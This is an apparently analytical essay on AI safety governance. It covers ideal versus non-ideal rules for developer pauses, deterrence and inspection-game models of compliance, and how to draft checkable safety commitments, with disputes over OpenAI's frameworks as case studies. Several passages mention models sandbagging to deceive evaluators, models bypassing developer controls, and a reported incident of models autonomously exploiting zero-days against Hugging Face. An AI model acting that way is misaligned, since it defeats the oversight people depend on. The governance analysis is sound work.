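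A careless developer is in a similar position if it lobbies for a weak rule by arguing that it won't follow a strict one. A legislature may have to take that threat into account, but the developer's unwillingness doesn't justify its conduct. Estlund goes further and, according to Valentini, denies that facts about human motivation should constrain political philosophy. In *Against Utopianism*, Enoch (2018) replies that the problem changes when there are several agents, because what one ought to do may depend on the wrongs others will commit.

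Both positions hold in the pause example. Each of the three developers might say it would pause if the others did, but that argument is valid only for the careful one. If the careful developer pauses alone, the users who move to its rivals add to the total risk. A lone pause by either careless developer never raises the total.

A designer can also concede too much by assuming that people will never act better than they do now, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska warn theorists. Rawls thought that people's inclination to injustice depends largely on their institutions. If he is right, expected compliance depends partly on the rule and its penalties, an effect that deterrence models try to estimate. The average score of 53 percent on the White House commitments was for pledges without penalties, and a law with fines might produce a different figure.

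One reply to the objection draws on Cohen's distinction between justice and what he called rules of regulation, which people arrive at by weighing justice against other values and the facts. A legislature can therefore write a concession into the operating rule and still condemn the conduct that made it necessary. Some philosophers think that, given this distinction, Rawls and Cohen disagree only about which of the two to call justice. Valentini suspects that the name matters, because people give claims of justice particular weight. Names probably matter in safety frameworks too, because companies will have little reason to read the ideal if a regulator puts it in a preamble and calls the operating rule "the standard".

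Reporting against both standards would give the full-compliance standard some practical use. Suppose the careful developer halves its risk and carries on, as its operating rule allows. Its report would show that it complied, and also that total risk is 2.0 when full compliance would bring it to zero. The careless developers account for 1.8 of that total. Kugelberg and Stemplowska defend full compliance as this kind of benchmark for measuring what is lost through non-compliance. Anthropic's framework draws a related distinction between the company's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry.

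The economist Amartya Sen doubts that anyone needs to know the ideal to compare the alternatives. A critic can compare a Dalí with a Picasso without knowing that the Mona Lisa is the best painting. Kugelberg and Stemplowska agree that a complete account of a just society may be unnecessary, but they insist that anyone who proposes a requirement should consider what would happen if everyone followed it, because everyone might. Some rules for partial compliance work badly when everyone follows them. Suppose each of the three developers must pause as soon as one of the others has. If all three comply, each waits for another to pause first, and total risk stays at 2.2.

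### Ideal theory in writing on AI

Writers on AI have mostly used the distinction for other purposes. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic fairness from a non-ideal perspective* (2020), applied it to mathematical definitions of fairness. According to Estrada's *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020), Fazelpour and Lipton argued that these definitions neglect some injustices, distort harms, obscure the social context and give little practical guidance. They recommended causal models of how an injustice arises, combined with human judgment about the setting. A lender, for example, might satisfy a definition that requires equal approval rates between two groups by giving members of the poorer group loans they can't repay. This would close the visible gap between the actual and the ideal but harm the borrowers, just as pill A does harm when taken without pill B.

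Estrada extends the criticism to AI ethics as a whole. He uses "ideal theory" as the philosopher Charles Mills did, to mean a habit of reasoning about idealised people and institutions while neglecting actual ones. Estrada suggests that the habit suits an interdisciplinary field because scholars with different training can easily agree that fairness is a virtue, but much less easily on what it requires in a particular case. Many of them also benefit from the support of the industry they study. He does not count publications, so his paper is better evidence of how the bias could arise than of how common it is.

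*The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment* (Pattison, 2025) distinguishes ideal from non-ideal approaches by their method. Developers improve language models by collecting judgments about which outputs are better, without first describing a perfectly just AI, and Pattison takes their success as evidence that progress doesn't require an ideal. This supports Sen's point about comparisons, but it leaves open what a developer should do when a competitor breaks its commitments.

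The criticism of idealisation does apply to how a designer writes a full-compliance standard. Kugelberg and Stemplowska draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's distinction between abstraction, which leaves details out, and idealisation, which assumes something false. A designer has to abstract, and may suppose that every developer does what it can. But a designer who supposes safeguards that nobody knows how to build is idealising, and developers could not meet the resulting standard even if they all tried.

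### Writing both standards down

For each important duty, a designer can state both standards and the route between them.

1. **The full-compliance standard.** State what each party should do if all the others do their part, and include only what the parties are able to do. In the pause example, all three developers stop when a model reaches the dangerous capability, and resume once they have safeguards that work.
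2. **The rule for expected compliance.** State who will probably default and what the others must then do. Name the estimate behind the rule and who made it. The careful developer might have to pause alone if an independent estimate finds that fewer than one sixth of its users would move, and otherwise to halve its risk. The careless developers still have a duty to pause, and their reports record a failure if they don't.
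3. **The conditions for moving from the second to the first.** State which events will tighten the operating rule and who decides whether they have happened. If one careless developer agrees to pause, for instance, the careful one has to reconsider, because a joint pause would reduce the original risk even if 60 percent of their users moved.

The full-compliance standard also helps a designer choose between interim measures that work equally well today. Kugelberg and Stemplowska compare two school reforms, one that encourages private schools to share resources with state schools and one that frees money for better teachers. Both would improve education, but someone who thinks an ideal system would have no private schools has a reason to prefer the second. Similarly, suppose the careful developer can halve its risk with a safeguard it keeps to itself or with one it shares with its rivals.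 Total risk is 2.0 either way until the rivals adopt the shared safeguard. Sharing is still better because it makes the full standard easier for the careless developers to meet.

The operating rule should also expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew it based on a new estimate of compliance. Without an expiry date, a developer that profits from the weaker rule has an incentive to delay the conditions that would bring in the stricter one.

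## Modelling whether each party will comply

Designing a rule around expected compliance requires an estimate of who will break it. Past conduct alone isn't enough to make that estimate, because a new rule changes what a party gains from a breach, how likely others are to notice, and what the party loses if they do. Simple models from economics and game theory show how these quantities interact. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, so the models are more useful for identifying which quantity deserves attention than for predicting a compliance rate.

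### When a penalty deters

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) applied economics to law-breaking. According to Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Becker treated an offender as someone who weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Let *g* be the gain from a breach, *p* the probability that an authority detects and punishes it, and *F* the penalty. If a party keeps the gain even when punished, a breach brings it *g* − *pF* on average. A party that cares only about this average complies if *pF* is at least *g*.

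Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a required test and releasing its model early, and the penalty is $200 million. To deter the developer, the probability of punishment must be at least 50/200, or 25 percent. This assumes that the developer keeps the gain even if it is fined, which is realistic because a fine does not take away the customers it won by releasing early. Other circumstances raise or lower the minimum.

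| Circumstance | Calculation | Minimum probability of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the gain | 50/200 | 25% |
| Authority also takes the gain away | 50/(50 + 200) | 20% |
| Bad publicity costs a further $50 million | 50/(200 + 50) | 20% |
| Developer also loses future business worth $90 million | 50/(200 + 90) | 17% |
| Developer can pay at most $120 million | 50/120 | 42% |
| Authority wrongly punishes 5% of compliant developers | 5% + 50/200 | 30% |

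*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds reputational loss to the penalty in a worked example on data protection. A company can spend 100 million rupees a year on compliance, or save the money and risk a penalty of 2.5 billion rupees and a reputational loss of 1 billion. If there is a 15 percent chance that a data breach occurs and the authority detects and punishes it, saving the money costs 525 million on average. The company would comply at any probability above 2.9 percent, so the paper identifies the authority's capacity to detect breaches, rather than the size of the fine, as the weak point. However, a developer that skips a test may never cause a visible accident, in which case an authority that waits for accidents would never punish it.

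Repeated dealings deter only a party that cares about the future. The $90 million in the table is the value of a government contract that earns $10 million a year, if the developer values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. If the developer expects the race to be over soon and values each year's income at half the previous year's, the same contract is worth $10 million. The minimum probability is then almost 24 percent, close to its original value.

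Since only the product *pF* matters, a designer could spend less on detection and raise the penalty instead. With a 1 percent chance of punishment, the penalty would have to be $5 billion. Many developers couldn't pay that, and those that could would have more reason to hide the breach. If doubling the penalty leads a developer to hide its conduct well enough to halve the chance of detection, the expected penalty stays the same.

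Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) includes these false alarms in a model of arms control. They are a practical concern for AI because a test result may be ambiguous, and a developer may doubt that careful work will protect it from a penalty.

All these calculations assume that each party weighs its gains against its risks. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which designs market rules that should be unprofitable for non-compliant AI providers, acknowledges that its guarantees depend on rational behaviour. Even a rational company may not act as the condition predicts if the manager who skips the test earns a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine. The designer then has to compare the manager's personal gain and risk.

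### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the probability of punishment as given, like the chance of rain. But an inspector decides how often to inspect, and that decision depends on how often developers break the rule. Treating a responsive opponent as part of nature is a mistake that Tsebelis (1989) named the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*.

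In the inspection game, a developer decides whether to violate a rule, and a regulator decides whether to inspect without knowing what the developer chose. Suppose an inspection costs the regulator $2 million and always finds a violation in time to prevent harm, while a missed violation costs it $40 million. The developer's gain and penalty are still $50 million and $200 million.

| Payoffs in $ million | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
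|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer −150, regulator −2 | Developer +50, regulator −40 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −2 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. The regulator then has no reason to pay for inspections, and once it stops inspecting, the developer stops complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, both sides choose at random. Each side's probabilities make the other side's two options equally good.

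- **The violation rate, *x*.** An inspection costs the regulator 2 whatever the developer does. Not inspecting costs it 40*x* on average. The two are equal when *x* = 2/40, or 5 percent.
- **The inspection rate, *y*.** Compliance brings the developer 0, and a violation brings 50 − 200*y* on average. The two are equal when *y* = 50/200, or 25 percent.

The penalty appears only in the second calculation. If it doubles to $400 million, the regulator inspects half as often, 12.5 percent of the time, and the violation rate stays at 5 percent. Tsebelis proved this in general. He also proved that larger rewards for compliance reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. He accepts that violations may fall at first, but the regulator then sees less need to inspect, and violations return to their old level.

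In this game, a designer can reduce violations only by changing the regulator's costs or its ability to detect them. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. If a missed violation costs the regulator only $4 million, because nobody blames it for the miss, the rate rises to 50 percent. If poor tests give an inspection only a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the regulator has to inspect half the time and the violation rate doubles from 5 percent to 10 percent.

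Tsebelis' result doesn't apply to a regulator that can't afford the equilibrium inspection rate. Suppose it can inspect only 10 percent of releases. With a penalty of $200 million, a violation costs the developer $20 million on average and gains it $50 million, so it always violates. Raising the penalty to $600 million makes the expected cost $60 million and brings violations down to 5 percent. Any further increase reduces inspections but not violations. A higher penalty can therefore make up for a small budget, but only until it is large enough that inspecting at full capacity would deter the violation.

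Theorists disagree about how far the result holds. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reached it again with two more models, but compared them with others that contradict it. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced calculating players with citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. In finite populations, chance eventually eliminated either crime or compliance, and very high penalties made it more likely that crime disappeared. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also worked well, while intermediate ones worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare compared with citizens, the penalty made no difference.

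People in that model only adopt strategies that some of their peers already use, so crime can't return once it has vanished. Developers can think of skipping a test without seeing anyone else do it, so the result is weak support for relying on high fines.

### Inspectors who commit in advance

The regulator does badly in the inspection game because it inspects less whenever developers comply. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) discusses an alternative called leadership, in which the inspector announces and commits to a strategy before the other party acts.

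If the regulator commits to inspecting a random 26 percent of releases, a violation loses the developer an average of $2 million (50 − 0.26 × 200), so the developer always complies. Violations fall from 5 percent to zero, and the regulator's average cost per release falls from $2 million to $0.52 million. A higher penalty now helps too. With a $400 million penalty, inspecting 13 percent of releases is enough, so deterrence costs half as much.

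The regulator may struggle to keep its commitment to inspect. Once every developer complies, it could save the $0.52 million it spends on inspections by stopping them, and developers know this. A statute can remove the temptation by fixing a minimum inspection rate, protecting the budget and having someone outside the regulator choose at random which releases to inspect.

A legislature must also avoid judging inspectors by the number of offenders they find. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors on public transport brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and there would be no fines. Low revenue may therefore mean that deterrence works, but it can also mean that inspectors are easy to avoid. Avenhaus suspects that Munich's habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise them.

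The regulator should announce the inspection rate but keep the dates secret. Even secret dates do not help much if the developer knows that only one inspection is coming. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses this problem. For example, a developer might face one inspection a year, in any of the four quarters, and, if caught in a violation, lose the gain and pay a penalty equal to it. In the paper's basic model, the inspector then visits in the first quarter with probability 1/5. If the visit is still to come, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second quarter, 1/3 in the third and certainty in the fourth.

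If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspected party complies until the visit and violates afterwards. The visit comes before the last quarter in 60 percent of years, so a violation follows in those years. Deciding at random each quarter whether to inspect would remove the safe period after the visit, but because the penalty is so low, the chance of an inspection would have to be at least 50 percent every quarter.

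A committed inspection rate can become too low as circumstances change. If the developer's gain doubles to $100 million, for example, inspecting 26 percent of releases no longer deters it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development could catch up faster. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but fewer than six after two years. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes more and more monitoring, and from month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to a country. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These dates depend on an illustrative scenario, but they are a good reason to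 set a date for reviewing an inspection rate.

A designer could also keep adjusting what the inspector earns. Agarwal and colleagues did this when training two AI models, one that solved programming problems and one that audited the answers. They adapted both models' rewards as the models' behaviour changed, and cut hallucinations (plausible but false answers) on programming benchmarks by as much as 52 percent. A legislature could not revise a regulator's incentives that often, but it could reconsider them each year.

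### Voluntary commitments in a race

So far the developer has had no competitors. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulate a race between two developers and ask whether it is better to punish all unsafe conduct or only broken promises. The simulation uses no data on real AI companies.

In each round, two developers each act safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and, in the main example, proceeds at speed 1.5. The developers share the income from each round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete about 100 steps wins a large prize, which they split if they finish together. If a developer wins by acting unsafely, a disaster may follow, and that developer then loses everything it earned.

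At a speed of 1.5, the probability of disaster divides the races into three zones.

- Below 33 percent, both developers together do better by taking the risk.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, they would do better if both were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads because it wins races.
- Above 78 percent, safe conduct spreads without any intervention.

Rules are needed only in the middle zone. A regulator that punishes unsafe conduct everywhere also suppresses risk-taking in the first zone, where it is beneficial in the model. Early in a technology's development, the regulator may not know which zone applies. Han and colleagues therefore let developers agree in advance to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both developers accept it, which makes five strategies possible.

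| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe partner | Yes | Acts safely if the other commits, otherwise unsafely |
| Punishing partner | Yes | Does the same, and punishes a partner that breaks the agreement |
| False promiser | Yes | Always acts unsafely |
| Independent safe developer | No | Always acts safely |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always acts unsafely, without punishment |

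Punishment slows the violator down. Under peer punishment, the partner that kept its promise imposes the penalty and also loses some speed. Under institutional punishment, an outside body imposes it, so partners don't need to punish. The simulation follows 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more and occasionally try something new, and records how often each strategy prevails.

With peer punishment, open risk-takers prevailed when the risk was low, and independent safe developers prevailed when it was high. Partners who punished prevailed in the first part of the intermediate-risk zone. Commitment plus sanctions did better than punishing all unsafe conduct in two situations. At low risk, punishment that slowed violators a lot and punishers only a little suppressed much of the beneficial risk-taking when developers did not have the option to commit. At intermediate risk, punishment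 that slowed the punisher as much as the violator left a lot of unsafe conduct, which commitments reduced. Results were similar with institutional punishment. When the risk was high, developers acted safely under either system.

Sanctions explain why developers don't benefit from making false promises, but they don't apply to a developer that never makes one. Han and colleagues explain that punishing partners deter such a developer by acting unsafely themselves when there is no agreement, so refusing to commit brings no advantage in speed. The threat could be dangerous in reality, since a second developer would drop its precautions. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes from a variant in which the willing partners stay safe even without an agreement.

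The case for leaving alone developers who openly take risks depends heavily on who suffers from a disaster. In the model, the unsafe developer loses only its own benefits. If a disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times the prize, risk-taking would be collectively worthwhile only below a 3.3 percent chance of disaster, instead of 33 percent. Developers' own incentives would not change, so they would need a rule whenever the chance of disaster was between about 3 and 78 percent. For the catastrophic dangers that safety frameworks address, a designer can't let developers escape the rule by declining to sign.

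The model also assumes that punishment always follows a broken promise. The stronger institutional penalty lowers a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while a safe competitor moves at 1. If the institution detects unsafe work in only a share *d* of rounds, the violator's average speed is 1.5 − *d*, so it still outpaces the safe competitor unless *d* is at least one half. The weaker penalty that Han and colleagues tested lowers the violator's speed only to 1, so the violator would stay ahead unless the institution detected unsafe work in every round.

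A third developer creates a problem that doesn't arise with two. If two commit and one refuses, the two must decide whether to keep their commitment to each other or drop their precautions to keep up with the third. Han and colleagues expect their main results to hold for larger groups, but leave commitments among more than two parties to future work. It is also doubtful that copying describes how a few companies behave when their managers and lawyers plan ahead.

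### Regulators, users and the press

Later models treat regulators as parties with interests of their own. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model developers and regulators alongside users and commentators (such as journalists). Their earlier work found that development was safe only if users based their trust on how effective the regulator was. Users would need a way to judge that, and the newer model lets commentators pay to investigate either developers or regulators.

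Their payoff tables show how information can replace a fine. Suppose a developer earns 10 if users adopt its product, and making the product safe costs 2. If users follow commentators who have investigated the developer, a safe product earns 8 and an unsafe one earns nothing. If the commentators guess and are wrong half the time, a safe product earns 3 on average and an unsafe one earns 5. An effective regulator that imposes a penalty of 6 would lower the unsafe product's average to 2, making the safe product more profitable again.

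Good reporting can also weaken the regulator's incentive to oversee developers. When commentators expose every unsafe developer, the regulator gets the benefits of adoption, such as tax revenue, whether or not it pays for effective oversight. A regulator that cares only about its own payoff would then leave oversight to the commentators. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that effective governance requires attention to the costs and incentives of good commentary.

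This mechanism fits risks that users want to avoid. A company may well reject an AI system that leaks its data, but it may not care whether the system could help someone else who is planning a cyberattack. For risks to outsiders, honest reporting will change customers' choices less than the model predicts.

### Unwilling or unable to comply

All these models treat a breach as a choice. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) questioned that assumption for international treaties. They argued that states generally intend to keep treaties because they negotiate terms that suit their interests and because reconsidering every obligation would take too much time and effort. They traced most breaches to ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time needed to make the social and economic changes a treaty requires. On this "managerial" view, clarifying the rules, reporting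 on conduct and offering technical help improve compliance more than sanctions do.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may show only that a treaty requires little. States prefer agreements that require few changes from what they would have done anyway, so they comply without much enforcement. An agreement that requires more also gives states more to gain from cheating, so the parties need stronger enforcement to sustain it.

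Under the deterrence condition, a $200 million penalty secures compliance with a rule that costs a developer $5 million to follow if the chance of punishment is at least 2.5 percent. A rule that costs $150 million needs a 75 percent chance, and even certain punishment would not secure compliance with a rule that costs $250 million. A perfect record under the cheapest rule is therefore little evidence that the developer will follow the others. The White House signatories' perfect record on reporting capabilities is likewise little evidence that they will keep their other commitments, because the reports also served as advertising.

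Both sides can be right about different duties, because some developers skip tests they could run and others can't build the safeguards they promised. Ambiguity is harder to classify in safety frameworks than in treaties. A treaty may be vague because dozens of governments had to agree on its wording, but a company writes its own framework and chooses how vague to make it.

A designer can partly separate the explanations for non-compliance by clarifying a duty, offering help and seeing whether the party then complies. In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, for example, a regulator could state plainly that each new model needs a tier. If OpenAI still assigned none, ambiguity would no longer be a plausible reason. If it did assign them, ambiguity might have caused the earlier omission, but OpenAI might also have complied because the regulator's attention made punishment more likely. Clarification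 and help usually take little enough effort to try first, provided that the developer doesn't release the model in the meantime.

### Combining developers, evaluators and deployers

A designer still has to combine the estimates for separate parties. Suppose protection works only if the developer applies its safeguards, the evaluator finds the dangerous capability and the deployer respects the restrictions on use. If they do their parts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their failures are independent, the probability that protection works is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, even though each party is more likely than not to do its part.

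Adding a second evaluator helps if only one evaluation needs to succeed. Two independent evaluators, each with a 20 percent chance of failure, both fail only 4 percent of the time, so the evaluation works 96 percent of the time and the whole chain works about 60 percent of the time.

Two evaluators can also fail for the same reason. Both may use a benchmark whose answers have leaked, receive the same restricted version of a model or depend on the same developer for fees. A model that sandbags may deceive both. Suppose each evaluator fails 20 percent of the time, and half of those failures come from a shared cause that makes both fail. The shared cause then occurs 10 percent of the time, and in the other 90 percent each evaluator fails independently with a probability of 1/9. Both now fail 11 percent of the time instead of 4, and the chain works only 56 percent of the time.

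| Single change | Probability that protection works |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| Halve the developer's failures | 53% |
| Add an evaluator with half its failures shared | 56% |
| Halve the evaluator's failures | 57% |
| Add an independent evaluator | 60% |
| Halve the deployer's failures | 61% |

Halving the deployer's failures helps most because the deployer is the least likely to comply. Raising one party's probability of complying by ten percentage points also helps most when that party is the deployer. It brings the overall probability to 58 percent, compared with 57 for the evaluator and 56 for the developer. The designer still has to compare costs. Using an independent evaluator achieves nearly as much as halving the deployer's failures, so it is the better choice if it costs much less.

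Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect when every party has to succeed. If a rushed launch makes the developer, evaluator and deployer fail together, their failures overlap, so all three succeed more often. With the same three probabilities, the chance that all three succeed could be as high as 70 percent if the failures overlap completely and as low as 40 percent if they never do. The 50 percent estimate is therefore right only if the failures are independent, even when each party's own probability is correct.

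The designer can also change how the parties depend on one another. If the developer tests its model well enough to trigger the safeguards itself, the evaluator only has to catch the developer's failures. The first stage then fails only if both parties fail, so it works with a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.2, or 98 percent. Including the deployer, the overall probability is about 69 percent. This arrangement works only if the evaluator can make a reluctant developer act, since finding a failure doesn't correct it.

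Assuming a single deployer is optimistic for a widely used model. If ten customers each independently respect the restrictions with a probability of 0.7, and misuse by any one of them defeats the protection, the original chain works only 2 percent of the time. To match the safety of the single deployer, each customer would have to comply with a probability of about 0.965.

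## Writing commitments that can be checked

All these estimates depend on someone being able to tell whether a party has complied. For many commitments nobody can, because the wording doesn't specify what the party has to do, when, or who decides. Two careful readers can then disagree about whether the same conduct was a breach, and the company will usually favor the reading under which it complied.

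### The parts of a commitment

The text of a checkable commitment settles seven things:

- The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force, such as a test score, an incident, a date or a competitor's release.
- The required action is a step that someone with access to the records could confirm.
- The deadline is a date, or a stage such as release that can't begin until the action is complete.
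- The decision-maker determines whether the trigger has occurred and whether the action is sufficient.
- The evidence consists of records that let a reviewer reconstruct the decision months later.
- The default is what the party does if the evidence is unclear or no adequate test exists.
- The amendment procedure settles who can change the text, with how much notice, and whether a change applies to models already under test.

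OpenAI adopted a rule with most of these parts after the Hugging Face incident. Under the rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A reviewer with the logs could find every alert that stayed unresolved for 30 minutes and check that the activity stopped. But "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI did not specify which logs it would keep or who could change the rule.

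The company's commitment to outside testing is much harder to check. If OpenAI judges that a release "warrants deeper testing", its Preparedness Framework commits it to work with third parties to evaluate the model independently, but only "when available and feasible". OpenAI could hardly breach this promise, because it decides both whether deeper testing is warranted and whether outside evaluation is feasible. The rewrite below uses illustrative numbers.

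| Part | Current commitment | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI judges that deeper testing is warranted | The model reaches the preset warning score on any automated test for a High or Critical capability |
| Action | Work with third parties to evaluate the model | Give two evaluators from a published list a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, with the tools OpenAI's own testers used |
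| Deadline | None | Give access at least 20 working days before release, and don't release the model until both reports arrive |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI | The head of testing certifies the scores, and a board committee confirms that the evaluators had access |
| Evidence | Reports to OpenAI's safety advisory group, and the group's reasoning | Also all test scores, dates of access, refused requests for access and the evaluators' full reports, for five years |
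| Default | No outside test if none is available or feasible | Treat a score within the margin of error as reaching the warning level, and postpone release if no evaluator is available |
| Amendment | OpenAI's leadership decides, on the advisory group's recommendation | Publish both texts 60 days ahead, and apply the old one to models already under test |

OpenAI already sets such warning scores for its automated tests, so the new trigger would require no new science. The default would change the company's incentives most, because a shortage of evaluators would delay the product instead of excusing OpenAI from outside testing, as it does now. The company would then have a reason to book evaluators early.

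Alaga and colleagues propose that a framework should be clear and complete enough for a third party to implement independently, much as a scientific paper's methods section should let others repeat the experiment. A designer can try this on a small scale by giving a draft and a dozen invented cases to two people who didn't write it. If their verdicts differ, the wording needs more work. Vague wording also divided the two scorers in the study of the White House commitments.

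### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Two of these parts, the trigger and the default, mattered when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it was the first to pass the thresholds OpenAI had set on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High level, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

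For models with this rating, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI rejected this interpretation. The company argued that the duty applied only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed that the model lacked this ability.

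The framework's table has separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, in a passage about models that could bypass OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column does not include that condition, which supports the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

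OpenAI's interpretation also has some basis, because the framework describes the risk that these safeguards address as arising when a model is also autonomous. A second table covers capabilities that OpenAI is still researching, and its row on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any category. The row supports OpenAI's interpretation if it covers only autonomous models, but supports the Midas Project's if it covers every High model. In its 2025 summary of the new framework, AI Lab Watch listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating, but qualified this with "probably".

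An appendix to the framework fits the Midas Project's interpretation better than OpenAI's, although it is only illustrative. It lists claims a developer could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, and the first is that the model can't act autonomously. A lack of autonomy would then be one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI would have to document it with tests. OpenAI instead interprets the requirement as never applying to a model that lacks autonomy.

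The quality of the tests therefore mattered a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these substitutes and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

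Outside testers found evidence for both sides. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, gave it challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of them.

OpenAI applied the safeguards for High cyber capability because it could not rule that capability out. It was also uncertain about autonomy, and its tests there were weaker, but it did without the misalignment safeguards because it had no evidence of autonomy. It monitored employees' use of the model and saw signs of a low tendency to misalignment, but the monitoring was too slow to prevent harm, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report.

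Any of the following three versions of the clause would have settled whether the duty applied.

| Does the trigger include autonomy? | Default if no reliable test exists | Safeguards due for GPT-5.3-Codex? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Yes |
| Yes | Treat the model as autonomous | Yes |
| Yes | Treat the model as not autonomous | No |

Only the last version leads to OpenAI's result. If the company had written that version down in advance, it would have had to defend dropping a safeguard on the grounds that nobody could measure the danger. The clause also needs to define "large-scale" with a number, such as how many employees have access, and to state that only the safeguards column creates duties. The same problem can arise between documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* overlaps with the Preparedness Framework in some areas, so the company should state which one prevails.

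OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify it in future versions. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have done so before the release. OpenAI had some warning, since it had predicted in its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that models would reach High cyber capability "in the near future". An amendment clause that applied each clarification only to models whose testing starts later could have prevented OpenAI from clarifying the text in its own favour on the day of release.

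The wording mattered more than it would have a few months earlier, because SB 53 had required OpenAI to follow its framework since January. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the Midas Project's case and points out that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. A commitment can name an independent body to resolve them, or at least state that an ambiguous clause should be read in its stricter sense until someone outside the company decides what it means.

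### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 raised a similar question about the higher threshold. It involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Several safety experts thought that at least one of them met OpenAI's definition of Critical, which would have required the company to halt further development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The company did not answer Fortune's question about the rating and said it would publish a technical report after a review.

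The first of the definition's two routes requires exploits for zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading covered the attack, since the model had worked on its own over a weekend and combined several zero-days. But he accepted that "all severity levels" left room for dispute. The phrase might require, for example, flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The word "many" is another obstacle, because a single attack can't show what a model would do against many systems.

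The second route, a novel attack on hardened targets, fits the incident better because it does not require a particular number or severity of flaws. Somebody would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the strategy was novel, and the framework defines neither term.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. That announcement did not apply the definition to the attack or separately mention the unreleased model. Astra, which OpenAI later designated as its first Critical model, had played no part in the attack, so it was not one of the models the experts had in mind. OpenAI may have been right about both of those models, since one successful attack may depend on luck or an unusually weak target, but outsiders had no way to check its reasoning.

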